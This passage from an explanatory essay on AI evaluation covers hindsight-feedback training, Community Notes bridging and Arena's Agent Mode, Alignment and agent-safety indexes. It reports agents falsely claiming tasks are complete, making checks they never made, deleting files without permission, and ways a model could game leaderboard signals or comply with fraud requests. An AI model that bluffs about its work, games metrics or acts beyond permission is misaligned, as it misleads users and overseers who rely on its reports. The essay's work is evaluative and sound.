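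| It will work | Buys the printer | +1 | −0.2 |
| The listing doesn't say | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on the immediate ratings favours the false assurance by one point, but training on the later ratings favours the honest reply, because six in ten buyers will be disappointed (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2).

Waiting for real deliveries would slow down training, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the consequences. It trained small models to advise simulated customers in an online shop, a setup similar to the Marketplace test in *Machine Bullshit*. Under ordinary RLHF, the customers' ratings rose while their purchases served them worse. In another version, a language model described a plausible outcome of each purchase before the customer rated the advice. Models trained on these hindsight ratings gave more truthful advice. When people tried both kinds of model, they were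 happier with the hindsight-trained model's advice once they learned what they had bought, and they regretted fewer purchases.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if the model in training produces it. In the printer example, a model that puts the chance of the printer working at 40% would simulate a useless printer six times out of ten, so its false assurances would get low ratings. But if the model wrongly puts the chance at 100%, it will simulate only satisfied customers. Hindsight simulation therefore does more to reduce bluffing than sincere mistakes.

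Shopping is also an easy case for hindsight feedback, because a customer soon finds out whether a printer works. A tenant who misreads her lease may not find out for a year, and someone who accepts a chatbot's view of a quarrel with a friend may never learn how the friendship would have gone otherwise. Counting return visits doesn't solve this, because users may come back for the flattery. Hindsight feedback changes what training rewards, but it doesn't affect a leaderboard as long as visitors vote within minutes of reading an answer.

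### Counting agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking keeps the same voters and question but gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which X uses to add corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's, and X shows a note to the public only if raters with different viewpoints support it.

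Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The model predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n* as a sum of four terms:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The average rating across the whole system is *μ*. The rater's leniency, *i_u*, is high for someone who calls almost everything helpful. The product *f_u f_n* is the effect of shared viewpoint, which is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The remaining term, *i_n*, is the note's own helpfulness, and X ranks notes by it.

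The system estimates all of these numbers from the ratings alone, by finding values that predict those ratings well. If one group tends to like the notes that another group dislikes, the calculation places the two groups at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale. On X, this scale largely follows the political left and right.

In an invented example, 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. Leniency and the overall average are both zero to simplify the arithmetic.

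| Note | Helpful, larger group | Helpful, smaller group | Helpful, all raters | Note's own helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks a politician | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Corrects a date | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 |

For the mocking note, helpfulness plus viewpoint must equal 1 and helpfulness minus viewpoint must equal 0, so both are 0.5. The note loses under bridging, although it would win a simple vote. The real calculation also shrinks every term towards zero, helpfulness more strongly than viewpoint, so a note is rated helpful only when the raters' viewpoints can't explain its popularity.

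The Community Notes that pass seem to be accurate. Allen, Desai and colleagues checked 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate (*Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, 2024). The figure may be lower for breaking news, where there is less published evidence to cite than there is for vaccines.

A bigger problem is that notes often appear too late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that after a note appeared, posts got about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than they otherwise would have. Over a post's whole life the reduction was much smaller, because most of the sharing had already happened. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.7 million notes in 2025 and found that more than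 90% were never shown to the public. Some of those were presumably bad, but others were accurate corrections on subjects where the two sides disagree.

Bridging would do little about most biases in votes on AI, because it removes a preference only if the preference divides the raters. People on the left and right may both like long answers with headings, and the calculation would count that shared taste as helpfulness. They may also share a misconception, in which case a wrong answer about leap years could win support from both groups.

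The Community Notes method looks more promising for political answers, where raters on each side reward a reply for taking their side. But it depends on many people rating the same note, while on Arena usually one visitor judges a pair of answers to their own question. A model can agree with a left-wing user in one chat and a right-wing user in the next, win both votes, and appear to have broad appeal. To detect this, Arena would have to show the same answers to people with different views.

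Bridging changes writers' incentives, because a note that pleases only one side is never shown. In 2025 X began to let AI programs write notes, while people continued to decide which ones to show by rating them. A developer who trains such a program on those ratings has a reason to make it write notes that both sides find convincing. That is a better target than pleasing one side, but raters who don't open a note's source are no better protected against a convincing error than the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

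### Arena's Agent Mode

In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that doesn't use head-to-head votes. It uses Agent Mode, where a visitor gives a single model a whole job, such as building a website, and the model plans the work, searches the web, runs commands and writes files. Arena scores the model on what happens during the job. It recorded 160,480 of these jobs in one week.

Arena picks the model at random for each session and, unlike in its ordinary battles, doesn't reveal the name afterwards. Random choice means that no model gets easier jobs or friendlier users than another, except by luck. Popularity can't bring a model more admirers here either, so two of the ways a bias can feed itself, exposure and the self-selected audience, are closed within the leaderboard. (Arena sometimes switches models in the middle of a session when a response is about to fail, which blurs the comparison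 slightly.)

A model's score on each signal is its average result minus the average across all *M* models:

$$\text{net improvement}_m = \bar Y_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bar Y_k$$

If users confirm success in 62% of one model's tasks, and the average for all models is 55%, the model's net improvement on that signal is 7 percentage points. Recent sessions count for more than old ones. Arena calls this a causal estimate, which is fair because of the random assignment, but it is the causal effect on the signals that Arena has chosen. Arena began with five signals. By 18 November it listed four:

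| Signal | At launch in June | In November |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether the user finally approves or disapproves of the task | The same, but Arena first called it "confirmed success" |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint | The same |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the fix after correcting the model | Turns that need no correction also count in the model's favour |
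| Bash reliability | How many more commands the model needs to get past its own error | How often the model's own mistakes make a command fail |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist | No longer listed |

Arena's help page, updated on 18 November, still explains steerability in the older terms, and does the same for bash reliability in one place, so the November column follows Arena's changelog for both. Bash is a program for running typed commands.

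The index has moved only partly from votes to behaviour, although Arena promotes it as going "far beyond human preference". User approval and praise were two of the original five signals, and a third, steerability, also depends on users' reactions. Because the headline score is an equal average of the signals, users' reactions accounted for 60% of it in June and account for 75% now that tool hallucination is no longer included.

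Approval at the end of a job is still better informed than most votes. Someone who has opened the website and clicked on the menu knows more about its quality than someone comparing two replies. Agent Mode therefore provides a form of hindsight feedback, but only on faults that appear before the session ends. A security hole in the website could take months to be discovered.

### How the new signals could go wrong

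Arena has already had to repair two of its signals, including its steerability score, which originally measured only what happened after a user corrected the model. A model that made 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixed 16 would have scored 80%, while one that made two and fixed one would have scored 50%, despite giving its user far less trouble. Arena changed the score on 30 September, explaining that the newest models need fewer corrections and had been getting no credit for it. A lab could have raised its score under the old version by training a model to make mistakes that are easy to fix.

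The bash score had a similar flaw. It counted any successful command after an error as a recovery, even an unrelated one, such as listing the files in a folder. It also ignored sessions without errors, and its simple rules sometimes treated a correct test or an empty search as a failure. Since 12 October an AI judge has decided which commands failed and why, and the score is the number of failures per command.

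The new version has an obvious weakness too, because a model could lower its failure rate by running harmless commands that it didn't need. If it had five failures in 50 commands, another 50 without a failure would cut its rate from 10% to 5%. Nothing suggests that a lab has trained a model to do this. But Constantin describes Arena as a leaderboard that every major lab uses, and Arena says it announces such changes partly for its customers, so labs are likely to know exactly what each signal rewards.

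The signals also rank models differently. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models using about a million coding sessions, and Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 107 points. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by four points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was ahead of both. Most of the overall lead must therefore come from praise, steerability or bash reliability. A buyer who mainly wants finished work could reasonably choose Opus 5.5, whose median task costs $8.60, compared with $33.11 for Fable 5.2. Publishing the signals separately shows buyers this tradeoff, which a single vote-based score would hide.

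### Counting false claims of completion

A user can approve a task that isn't finished. Arena found that when a request has several parts, agents usually cover all of them, and when they fail, they typically leave one part incomplete. Less often, the agent presents incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who believes the bluff may approve the work and thank the agent, and both raise the agent's score.

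The Arena Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, counts three kinds of failure against a model: acting beyond what the user asked for or permitted, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming that a task is complete when it isn't. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they never made.

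*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, in which an agent creates a false impression of success, in 1.8% of a set of coding sessions. If all of those users had been fooled, the agents' apparent success rate would have been at most 1.8 percentage points too high. That error is small for a ranking, unless some models oversell much more than others. It matters more to users, because the same rate in the million sessions behind Arena's coding index would leave about 19,000 people with work that was worse than they had been told.

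The Alignment Index is Arena's only measure that directly penalises an agent for persuading a user of something false about its own work. But Arena publishes it alongside the main agent index and doesn't include it in the headline score, so successful deception still raises a model's main ranking even though it lowers the model's Alignment Index ranking. How much this hurts the developer depends on whether customers read the Alignment Index and whether the developer uses similar checks in training. Penalising deceptive completion in the headline score would give labs a stronger reason to reduce it, but also a stronger reason to train models to evade Arena's detection method.

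### What only users can supply

Votes and other popularity signals also carry information that tests and rubrics lack. Test writers have to guess what people will want, and a developer who relied on a fixed set of tasks would not learn how people use Arena. Its heaviest users in June were building, among other things, a live schedule of televised sports, an autopilot for an underwater vehicle and a study tracker. In about 8% of sessions, the model had taken in at least a million tokens by the end, far more than most test questions contain. People also tended to start by handing over a whole job and take back some control after the first response.

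For some requests, approval is most of what matters. A birthday poem could meet a rubric's requirements to rhyme and mention the person's name, yet still be one that nobody would want to read aloud. Users can also report faults that no test covers yet, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI had no check for before release.

The public can choose the questions without grading the answers. Arena did this for its first agent safety leaderboard, released on 3 December 2026. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, including requests involving fraud, hacking and invasions of privacy. It gave each request to each of 15 open-weight models five times, in an isolated environment with no internet access, and other AI models judged whether the agent had helped.

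User approval would have been a misleading measure here, because a fraudster is pleased when the agent cooperates. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts at the same request, the average rose to 28.8%. In 29.5% of cases, a model that eventually refused had already taken some action, so someone who read only its final reply would have thought it safe.

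The leaderboard is a preview that leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next. Nobody in the test argued with the agent after a refusal, as a determined fraudster would, and the AI graders may make mistakes. But a lab can't improve its score by making refusals friendlier, and the requests came from real users rather than from a test author imagining what a criminal might ask.
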